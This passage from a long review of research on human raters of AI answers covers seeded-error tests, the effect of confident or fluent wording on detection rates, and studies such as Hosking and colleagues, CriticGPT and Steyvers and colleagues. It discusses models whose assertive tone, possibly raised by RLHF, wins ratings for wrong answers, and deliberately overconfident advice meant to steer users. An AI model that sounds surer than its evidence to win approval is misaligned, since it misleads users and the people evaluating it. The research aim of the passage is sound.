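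The two sets of results are compatible. Money made people more sceptical of bad advice about films, where some of them knew the answer. It did little for laypeople faced with surgery questions, probably because they didn't know enough to do better, however hard they tried. Researchers can tie pay to accuracy only on items where they know the answer, so seeded errors are useful for this too. Paying raters for agreeing with each other is a poor substitute, because it rewards them for guessing which answer the others will like.

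### Hiding who wrote the answer

Raters judge the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people comments on news articles and asked how logical each one was, from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because it is traditional. Some participants saw no label. The others saw the same label on every comment, which said that the author was a human, an AI, a human with AI help or an AI with human help. The comments were the same under every label.

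The label made no clear difference to the ratings of sound comments. Comments with a fallacy scored 3.35 under the human label and 3.37 under "human with AI assistance", but only 2.53 under the AI label and 2.40 with no label. Participants who saw either of these first two labels also spent less time on the task, about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the others, probably because they trusted the author and read less critically. Participants reported similarly high confidence whether or not a comment contained a fallacy, so their confidence did not help identify careless judgements.

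The experiment used short opinion comments whose flaws a careful reader can find without outside knowledge, so the effect may differ in size for factual answers. It can also differ in direction. Nahar and colleagues cite work in which people rate writing lower when they learn that AI was involved, and other work in which people prefer an AI system's advice because they think it more capable. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to hide the source from raters. This matters most when comparing human and model answers. McAleese and colleagues hid the source from the contractors who compared critiques. Telling raters that "one of these is from our new model" would defeat the purpose of hiding the source.

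### Giving raters a model's criticism

Since models can find errors that people miss, researchers have tried showing raters a critique, a list of possible faults written by a model. In the summary experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave some raters eight of these criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for raters without help, and took hardly any longer. They also gave lower scores, with the average for model-written summaries falling from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. To check whether raters had also accepted false criticisms, the researchers asked the writers of the flawed summaries to judge whether each criticism was valid. The writers accepted 71% of the criticisms from raters with help and 73% from raters without, so the raters with help did not find more flaws by lowering their standards.

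Two years later, McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than reviewers working alone. The model reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did, and the rate for reviewers working with it was in between.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This gap overstates how much the critiques helped, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers. Still, the results show that the first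 raters had passed a good number of faulty answers as flawless.

More recent studies show that the form of the help matters. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for their raters. Raters who saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence relied on it too much. Raters who saw only its search results and the passages it had selected did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. The researchers got the best result, 91.3%, by accepting the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the other sentences to people who saw only the evidence. Once raters had improved with practice, however, the evidence no longer helped them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse. A pilot on the first day may therefore overstate how much an assistant helps over a long study.

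*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts for subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions on the screen. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Models scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from unaided people. Raters who evaluate a model should therefore not see suggestions from that model, and probably not from a closely related one either.

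### Testing raters with seeded errors

Published detection rates come from particular raters and tasks, so a new study has to measure its own. It does this with pairs of answers that are identical except for one error.

1. Collect correct answers to questions like those in the main study, and have an expert confirm that they contain no errors. An unnoticed error here would make a careful rater look like one who raises false alarms.
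2. Copy each answer and change one claim so that it is false, keeping the length, tone and layout. Record which words changed and why they are wrong, and have a second person confirm that raters could discover the error with the time and sources they will have.
3. Split the raters so that each one sees only one version of every answer, with equal numbers of flawed and correct answers overall. A rater who saw both versions would spot the difference by comparing them.
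4. Mix these answers with ordinary ones, in random order, under the same time limit, tools and pay as the main study.
5. Ask raters to mark the passage they think is wrong and say why. Count a detection only if this matches the recorded error.
6. Divide the number of detections by the number of flawed answers shown, which gives d. Then divide the number of correct answers that raters flagged by the number of correct answers shown, which gives the rate of false alarms, f.

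Suppose raters see 200 flawed answers and 200 correct ones. They flag 104 of the flawed answers but point to the actual error in only 80 of them. They also flag 30 of the correct answers. Then d = 80 / 200 = 40% and f = 30 / 200 = 15%. Without step 5, d would be 104 / 200 = 52%. Raters accepted the other 96 flawed answers, so the false positive rate is 96 / 200 = 48%.

The results should be broken down by error as well as by rater, because one obvious mistake can account for many of the detections. The estimate of d is also less certain when the judgements cover only a few errors than when the same number of judgements is spread over many.

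Planted errors may differ from the ones that models make. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs planted by contractors were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than a sample of real bugs that raters had already reported. That sample leaves out real bugs that raters had missed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether planted bugs are harder to catch than real ones in general. A good alternative is to have an expert write corrected versions of wrong answers that a model gave.

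### When the wrong answer wins

The detection rate can be turned into a rough forecast of votes. Take a pair like the one about Rome and New York, where one answer is right but hedged and the other is wrong but assertive. Assume that raters who notice the error always reject the wrong answer. The others choose the more assertive answer with probability s, the style choice rate. The wrong answer then wins only if the rater misses the error and also goes for the assertive tone, so

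P(wrong answer wins) = (1 − d) × s.

With s = 0.7 and d = 0.4, the wrong answer wins 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the votes. If d falls to 0.2, it wins 56%. It wins more than half of the votes whenever d is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is about 0.29 for s = 0.7.

| Style choice rate (s) | Wrong answer's share of votes at d = 0.2 | Share at d = 0.4 | It wins most votes if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% | never |
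| 0.6 | 48% | 36% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 42% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 48% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 54% | 44% |

These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, unaided raters found 27% of the hidden flaws, which would put them just under the 29% line if their s were 0.7. But nobody measured their s, and the writers had hidden those flaws on purpose.

The formula makes several crude assumptions. Raters who notice a small error may forgive it, which would raise the wrong answer's share. The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose raters wrongly flag the correct answer 15% of the time, whether or not they have noticed the real error, and go by tone when they flag both answers or neither. With d = 0.4 and s = 0.7, the wrong answer's share then rises from 42% to 49%.

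The formula also treats all raters as alike. Suppose half of them catch 80% of errors and choose at random when they miss one (d = 0.8, s = 0.5), while the other half catch no errors and choose the assertive answer 90% of the time (d = 0, s = 0.9). The averages are again d = 0.4 and s = 0.7, but the wrong answer wins 50% of the votes, because the raters who miss the most errors are also the most swayed by tone. Estimating d and s for each rater, or at least for each group of raters, is therefore better than multiplying two averages.

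Finally, a confident tone might make errors harder to notice, in which case d depends on the wording. A seeded-error test with only neutrally worded answers would then overestimate d for assertive ones, so the test should include both.

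## Testing whether a confident tone changes the ratings

A confident tone can raise the style choice rate, s, or lower the detection rate, d. To measure either effect, researchers have to make an answer's wording more or less confident without changing its claims, then compare the ratings.

### Designing the test

The seeded-error test already supplies a correct and a flawed version of each answer, so the researcher can write each version in three tones. For the question about Rome and New York, the correct answer could read "I think Rome is further north", "Rome is further north" or "Rome is definitely further north". The plain version is worth including because chatbots usually write that way and people tend to treat it as confident.

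Each rater sees only one version of an answer. One group of raters scores overall quality, another marks errors, and a third rates how assertive each answer sounds, to check whether the rewording worked. The groups should be separate because looking for errors changes how people score. Hosking and colleagues collected quality scores from raters who had just checked for errors and from raters who had not. The scores from the raters who had checked followed the errors more closely in almost every category.

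The researcher also needs the false-alarm rate f, the share of correct answers that raters flag, for each tone. Suppose raters flag 40% of flawed answers when the wording is hedged and 30% when it is emphatic. If they also flag 20% of correct hedged answers and 10% of correct emphatic ones, the hedges probably just made them more likely to flag any answer. If f is 15% in both tones, the emphatic wording made them miss more errors.

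Small studies can't reliably detect a difference of that size. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop in d from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 350 judgements of flawed answers in each tone. Detecting a drop from 50% to 30% takes about 90. Both figures assume independent judgements, so a study in which many raters judge the same few errors needs more.

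### How much errors count towards a score

Hosking and colleagues ran the best-known test of tone, on models from 2023. The first of its three parts measured how much various faults lower a score, before the researchers changed the tone.

The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models wrote most of them: MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two versions of Command, a model made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. The rest were reference texts written by people. Crowd workers saw two answers at a time and marked ten types of error: harmful content, language mistakes, claiming abilities that a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. Each answer got four sets of marks, and the most common verdict was used. Agreement between raters, corrected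 for chance, was lowest for factual errors (0.64) and highest for refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

To link these marks to the quality scores from the other group, the researchers used a Lasso regression. It predicts each score from the errors in the answer by choosing the weights w that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where yᵢ is the score of answer i, xᵢⱼ is 1 if that answer contains error type j and 0 if it doesn't, b is a constant, and α, here 0.01, sets the size of a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes weak or rare predictors to exactly zero. Six of the ten error types kept a weight, with refusals far ahead of factual errors.

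An error type can get a weight of zero even if raters care about it. With 0-or-1 marks, a penalty of this form lowers the weight of an error type that occurs in a share p of answers by roughly α / (p(1 − p)) points. Raters marked harmful content in about 0.3% of answers, so it would have to lower the score by about 3 points, on a scale from 1 to 5, to get any weight. Hosking and colleagues note that the types without a weight were the rarest. The same arithmetic supports their main finding. Raters marked refusals in about 2% of answers and factual errors in about 6%, so the penalty shrinks the weight of refusals more, and their true lead over factual errors is probably larger than the regression suggests.

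Factual errors had little weight in the scores. Raters may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and not minded much. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Raters scored the mismatched answers that served as an attention check ("distractors") below the answers they were paired with more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. They also rated the distractors less factual and more self-contradictory, although answering the wrong request changes neither quality. If a bad first impression can lower a text's factuality ratings, a confident tone could plausibly raise them, even when the text is false.

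### Fewer errors noticed in assertive answers

In the second part, the researchers put a hidden instruction before each request. They used one instruction to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", one to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and two others to use simple or complex language. A baseline had no extra instruction. They also replaced the reference texts with answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, for a total of 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowd workers scored quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

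| Instruction | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | By the researchers | Request misrepresented, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did under every instruction. They marked about one error for every eleven that the researchers found in assertive answers, one for every five in baseline answers, and more than one for every two in cautious answers. These ratios compare totals, and the two groups may have marked different answers, so they are not detection rates. Crowd workers also judged the cautious answers less factual than the baseline ones, while the researchers judged them more factual. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they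 made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The marks for misrepresenting the request follow the same pattern, although a rater can catch this fault by comparing the answer with the request. Repetition is also visible on the page, yet the researchers found it in 10.5% of assertive answers and the crowd workers in only 1.2%. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain these results, and people seem to read confident text less critically. Complex language had no comparable effect on the marking of factual errors. Crowd workers marked them about equally often in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%), while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

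The researchers' own marks are the weakest part of the evidence, because the researchers knew the hypothesis and could hardly avoid seeing which answers were assertive. Their percentages also rest on few cases. The figures for factual errors match 6 flawed answers out of 48 cautious ones, 12 out of 59 at baseline and 14 out of 57 assertive ones, so the difference between the cautious and assertive answers could be chance. The difference in the crowd workers' marks is better supported, because it covers about 300 answers per instruction before exclusions. Crowd workers marked less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, which is a large gap even if all three sets contained equally many errors. Some of the extra marks on cautious answers may be false alarms, which the study did not count separately.

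The instructions also changed much more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command gave a baseline recipe that involved pricking each sloe with a pin. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Under the assertive one, it gave a different recipe, which involved boiling the berries in sugar and water. The three answers make different claims, so a difference in their ratings could come from content rather than tone.

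Refusals made the comparison harder still. The cautious instruction raised them from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and the researchers left refusals out of the main analysis. The cautious answers that remained were probably responses to easier requests, which may be another reason why they had fewer errors. (With refusals included, the conclusions were much the same.)

The raters were also in a hurry. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check both answers for false claims and other faults. The study therefore shows how tone affects the ratings of rushed crowd workers, who produce many preference scores, but leaves open how it affects those of careful raters.

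### Assertiveness and quality scores

The third part of the study examined whether training on preference scores might make models more assertive. Across the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity. A linear fit on the assertiveness ratings would therefore account for about 46% (0.68 squared) of the variation in quality scores.

The correlation doesn't show which causes which. Raters may like an answer because it sounds sure, or a good answer may sound sure because it is complete and well organised. This is harder to settle because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and they may call an answer persuasive because they think it is good. The instructions give some causal evidence. Assertive and complex answers scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious ones scored lowest, but the cautious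 answers were also less complete.

Hosking and colleagues then compared Llama 2 13B with Command 52B and found that Llama 2's answers were more assertive at the same quality score. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF, so the researchers suggested that RLHF might raise assertiveness faster than quality. They called the evidence preliminary, and the models do differ in other ways. They come from different companies, Command is four times the size of Llama 2, and Llama 2 ran with a standard instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. Crowd workers marked 19.8% of Llama 2's answers as irrelevant, against 3.2% of Command's. Both models had also learned from human preferences, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human feedback. A fair test would train two copies of the same model in different ways.

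The comparison is better evidence for a smaller claim, that a model can score well without sounding confident. Command's answers were less assertive than Llama 2's at the same level of quality.

### Changing only the wording

Later experiments kept the content fixed. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) took eight answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave to difficult medical questions and changed only the opening words. They replaced the initial "Yes" or "No" with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

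The 404 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had to answer each question and could use any source. One group saw plain AI answers. Two other groups each saw one of the two hedging styles on a random half of the answers, and a fourth group saw no AI answers. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
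|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the improvement came from questions that the AI got wrong. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, which depends on four wrong answers. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

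The hedges seem to have worked by making people check the answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. The figure was 19% for people given plain AI answers and 93% for people without AI. Raters therefore put less effort into finding errors when an answer sounds confident.

People did better with the system that used first-person hedges, but they rated it lower. Asked how much they wanted to use the system, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 2.91 with those hedges and 3.25 with none. Less trust was appropriate for a system that was wrong half the time, but a developer who looked only at that rating would have removed the hedges. Impersonal hedges didn't lower the rating, so it depends on how doubt is worded as well as how much is expressed.

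A few words can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for several dozen opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", but not the gap between 4% and 96%.

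The effect also differs between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They never saw the model's answer, so they could base their choice only on the question and the wording.

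Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on strongly confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. People also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so listeners learn less from a hedge. A study that pools raters from several languages would therefore mix different effects of the same tone. People relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, perhaps because "I am 100% sure" sounds slightly defensive, so the test should include the plain version.

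Like the studies above, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) was an advice study, but its participants also rated each piece of advice. For each of 20 logic puzzles, the 184 participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The AI was scripted to be right on 10 puzzles. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy on 8 puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on 7, and was moderate on 5.

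Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence of the advice matched its correctness, and by 2 points when it didn't. People were more likely to give up a correct answer when wrong advice sounded sure, and they mostly kept their own wrong answer when correct advice sounded unsure.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was, from 1 to 4. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice averaged 1.87, a gap of 0.61. The gap between advice whose confidence matched its accuracy and advice whose confidence didn't was 0.12. If the highly confident advice was right more often, it deserved part of its higher rating. Fregosi and colleagues also showed everyone the puzzles in the same order, so puzzle difficulty could have affected both gaps. Still, the ratings appear to have depended far more on how sure the AI sounded than on whether its confidence was justified.

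### The confidence heuristic

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that people take a human adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a mental shortcut they call the confidence heuristic. The classic study, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely several stocks were to rise in value. One adviser gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated estimates, while the other gave extreme, overconfident ones. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and two of the experiments showed that the adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable he seemed.

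The students could have compared the estimates with the outcomes, but most apparently didn't. Other psychologists have argued that people stop relying on confidence once they have clear evidence of how well it matches a source's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues cite Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) for the related point that people rely on confidence most when information about accuracy is missing or ambiguous. Raters of model answers usually lack that information, because they see only one or two answers from an anonymous model and nobody tells them afterwards which claims were true.

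People differ in how they use the shortcut. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when other cues suggested that the situation was fairly certain. Advisers who made several predictions could seem more expert with lower average confidence, as long as their confidence varied more from one prediction to the next. This makes sense, because someone who is equally sure about everything has probably not thought much about any of it. In a rating study, the style choice rate will therefore depend on who the raters are, and hedging one doubtful claim may lower an answer's ratings much less than hedging every claim.

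### When confidence is good evidence

One objection to calling this a bias is that people who sound sure usually know more than people who don't, so it is sensible to treat confidence as evidence. A rater who can't check a claim about tax law has little to go on besides tone, which provides at least some information.

How much information it carries follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that an answer is right, given its tone = overall odds that it is right × P(tone if right) / P(tone if wrong).

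Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 80% of the time, so the overall odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. It uses an assertive tone for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An assertive answer then has odds of 4 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 6 to 1, or an 86% chance of being right, and a hedged answer has odds of 4 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 1 to 1, or 50%. The rater should prefer the assertive one. But if a second model is also right 80% of the time and uses an assertive tone for 90% of both its right and wrong answers, each answer has an 80% chance of being right whatever its tone, so the rater can't learn anything from the tone. Confident answers are usually right for both models, but for the second this is only because most of its answers are right.

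Rathi and colleagues published figures that allow a rough estimate of this ratio. They had three models answer English exam questions and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, then counted how often the strongly confident answers were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy of strongly confident answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.7% | 64.4% | 0.9 |
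| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4% | 62.0% | 1.1 |

The ratios are approximate, because the two accuracy figures may not cover exactly the same answers. Confident wording was evidence of a correct answer for GPT-4o but almost no evidence for the two Llama models, and a reader of the Llama answers would have had no way to know this. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better or worse calibrated, so anyone who wants to use the defence has to measure the ratio for the models in question.

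A second version of the defence is that overconfidence can be useful even if the tone carries no extra information, because people ignore good advice that sounds lukewarm. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found experimental support for this. Participants chose between two answers to questions such as which US city a photo showed or whether a comment was sarcastic, by moving a pointer on a scale from one answer to the other. They then saw advice, presented as an AI's, as a mark on the scale and could move their pointer. The advice was actually the average of earlier participants' answers. It was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

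People changed their response only about half of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict when they would change it and by how much, and then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. With A as the log-odds of the AI's original estimate, the distorted version was

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))).

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the estimate unchanged. Raising β sets a minimum confidence, so that with β = 1 the AI never appears less than 73% sure. The recommended answer always stays the same. The search produced a large β, so the best advice for these participants never sounded doubtful.

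The researchers tested this on new participants, and the exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), Stanford HAI's news account of the study, reports gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for identifying a painting's period and by 1.7 points for the city photos. Each task had only 50 participants, split between normal and exaggerated advice, so the gain for any single task is uncertain. The improvement was statistically significant across the American and British participants combined.

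The gains were larger on the tasks where the AI's advice was more accurate. It was right on about 90% of the paintings and 87% of the city photos, but only 78% of the time on the other two tasks. The gain also rose with the accuracy of the advice in the researchers' simulation, from 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time to 1.9 points at 79% and 3.1 points at 85%. A straight line through the lower two values gives a gain of zero at about 73% accuracy, near the top of the range of people's own accuracy before advice, which was 64% to 73% depending on the task.

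That is roughly where it should be. On a two-way question, suppose the AI is right with probability q and the person with probability h, independently of each other. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

q(1 − h) / (q(1 − h) + h(1 − q)),

which is more than one half exactly when q is greater than h. For the paintings, with q = 0.90 and h = 0.64, the AI wins 84% of the disagreements, so anything that makes people defer to it helps. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, q was 0.50 and people without AI reached h = 0.74. The AI then wins only 26% of the disagreements, and people who saw its plain, confident answers did indeed do worse than people who saw none.

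The defence can also fail when the AI is better than the person on average. People most need to know whether to trust the AI's advice when they disagree with it, and confidence may be least informative then. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert players teamed up with AI agents in a question-answering game. When human and AI disagreed, the models' reported confidence was close to useless for telling who was right. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, or whether people learn to discount an AI that always sounds sure. They say that the method is not suitable for practical use and can mislead people.

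The Stanford result is even less reassuring for rating studies, because it concerns a person who wants the right answer and gains by deferring to a better source, whereas a rater's job is to judge the source. If a rater can't check a claim and accepts it because the model sounds sure, the score reflects the model's expressed confidence and gives the researcher no independent evidence that the claim is correct. The general accuracy of AI also doesn't help a rater choose between two model answers that contradict each other. Only the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule does, and it can differ between models.

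A researcher can easily measure the ratio before collecting any ratings by counting how often each model's assertive and hedged answers are right on a few hundred questions with known answers. If the ratio is close to 1, any effect of tone on the scores is unrelated to accuracy. If it is well above 1, raters who follow the tone will often pick the right answer, but the researcher can already identify that answer from the answer key.

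## Testing whether fluent, long or well-formatted answers hide errors

Besides tone, raters respond to smooth wording, length, lists, headings and citations, any of which could raise the style choice rate s or lower the detection rate d. These features are harder to test than tone because they often improve the answer. For example, a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a citation can help a rater catch a false claim.

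### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in a statement. One theory holds that people treat this ease as a sign that the statement is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the theory by changing only the colour of the print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones about as often as chance.

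The difference between easy and hard statements was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen judgement of an easy statement would be higher than one of a hard statement only about 54% of the time. By comparison, a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found that repeating a statement had an effect of 0.49 standard deviations.

The colour effect may not be reliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online experiments in which participants read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. After combining these results with published studies, the researchers concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. Studies of print colour are therefore weak evidence that polished answers seem truer, and chatbots mostly print answers in one colour.

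Zhang and Schwarz (2023) note that rhyme and accent affect how true a claim seems, and they expect people to accept a statement more readily when it uses common word combinations. If they are right, raters should accept language models' statements more readily, because the models learn to write the words that most often follow each other.

People may learn from experience to judge statements that are easy to process as true, since ease and truth tend to go together. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, this tendency reversed after a learning phase that changed the relationship between the two. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link harder to reverse when people learned from repeated statements than when they learned from differences in colour. Practice with feedback might therefore teach raters to rely less on smooth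 prose. The practice set would need both right and wrong polished answers, or raters could learn to distrust good writing.

### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published an experiment that people still cite as proof that style beats substance. They hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him the name Dr. Fox and an impressive fake biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to Armstrong (1980), the talk consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant humour. It lasted an hour, with 30 minutes for discussion, and was heard by 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators over three occasions. They rated it clear and stimulating, and none of them realised it was nonsense. Education Week (2014) reports that nine said they had read Dr.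 Fox's publications.

Naftulin and colleagues concluded that satisfaction with a lecture may reflect only an illusion of having learned. Their evidence was weak because they had no comparison lecture with real content, and they asked the audience whether the talk had stimulated their thinking, which a bad talk can also do.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) repeated the study with the original video and several samples of students, and every sample again rated the lecture highly. The students had enjoyed it, but when asked directly, they did not believe they had learned anything. A preference score would have recorded only their enjoyment, so a rating form should also ask raters what they learned from the answer.

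Discover describes another experiment on the effect, in which 207 students watched lectures that differed in expressiveness and amount of content. The students then rated the lecture they saw and took a 26-question test. They scored higher after expressive lectures and after lectures with more content, but their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. Good writing in model answers could likewise keep ratings from reflecting how much the answers contain.

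### Errors against brevity and bad grammar

*Style Over Substance*, the 2023 study whose crowd workers had almost no preference between short correct answers and short false ones, also compared factual errors with other faults. The researchers chose 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each, varying the length, factual errors and quality of the English. They checked and edited the answers by hand. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Then 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table shows the Elo ratings for overall quality.

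| Answer | Approximate length | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors | 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct but short | 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to preferring it about 58% of the time. They rated it level with the correct answer in bad English. Experts ranked it far below both correct answers. But they preferred a long answer to a short correct one when its only error was a minor one that is easy to miss and forgive, such as an invented name or a wrong number.

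The study's broad claim, that judges rate answers with factual errors above short or ungrammatical ones, therefore fits the crowd workers much better than the experts. The experts' figures are also rough, because some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons, which leaves a margin of error on the order of 100 points. They qualified as experts by holding a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, which is better evidence of their English than of their knowledge of each subject.

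The researchers point out that "level of detail" was one of the scoring criteria, so some raters who chose the longer answer were following instructions. Anyone testing for length bias should first check that the scoring criteria don't reward length.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added factual errors, invented references or rich formatting to existing answers and measured how often the judges' choices changed. Human judges were vulnerable to these changes, to a degree that depended on the kind of change. Invented references are a particularly useful test because they make an answer look better supported without adding any true information.

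### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much people believe models' answers, which is different from which answers they prefer. Each of 301 participants recruited through Prolific saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words.

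The researchers used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To compute it, they sorted the judgements into M bins by stated probability and calculated

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of judgements in bin m, N is the total number, conf is the average stated probability in the bin and acc is the share of answers that were right. If people say 90% for half of the answers and those are right 60% of the time, and say 50% for the other half and those are right 50% of the time, the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The second measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

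Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence with the model's internal confidence, which they read from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. Participants never saw those probabilities.

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
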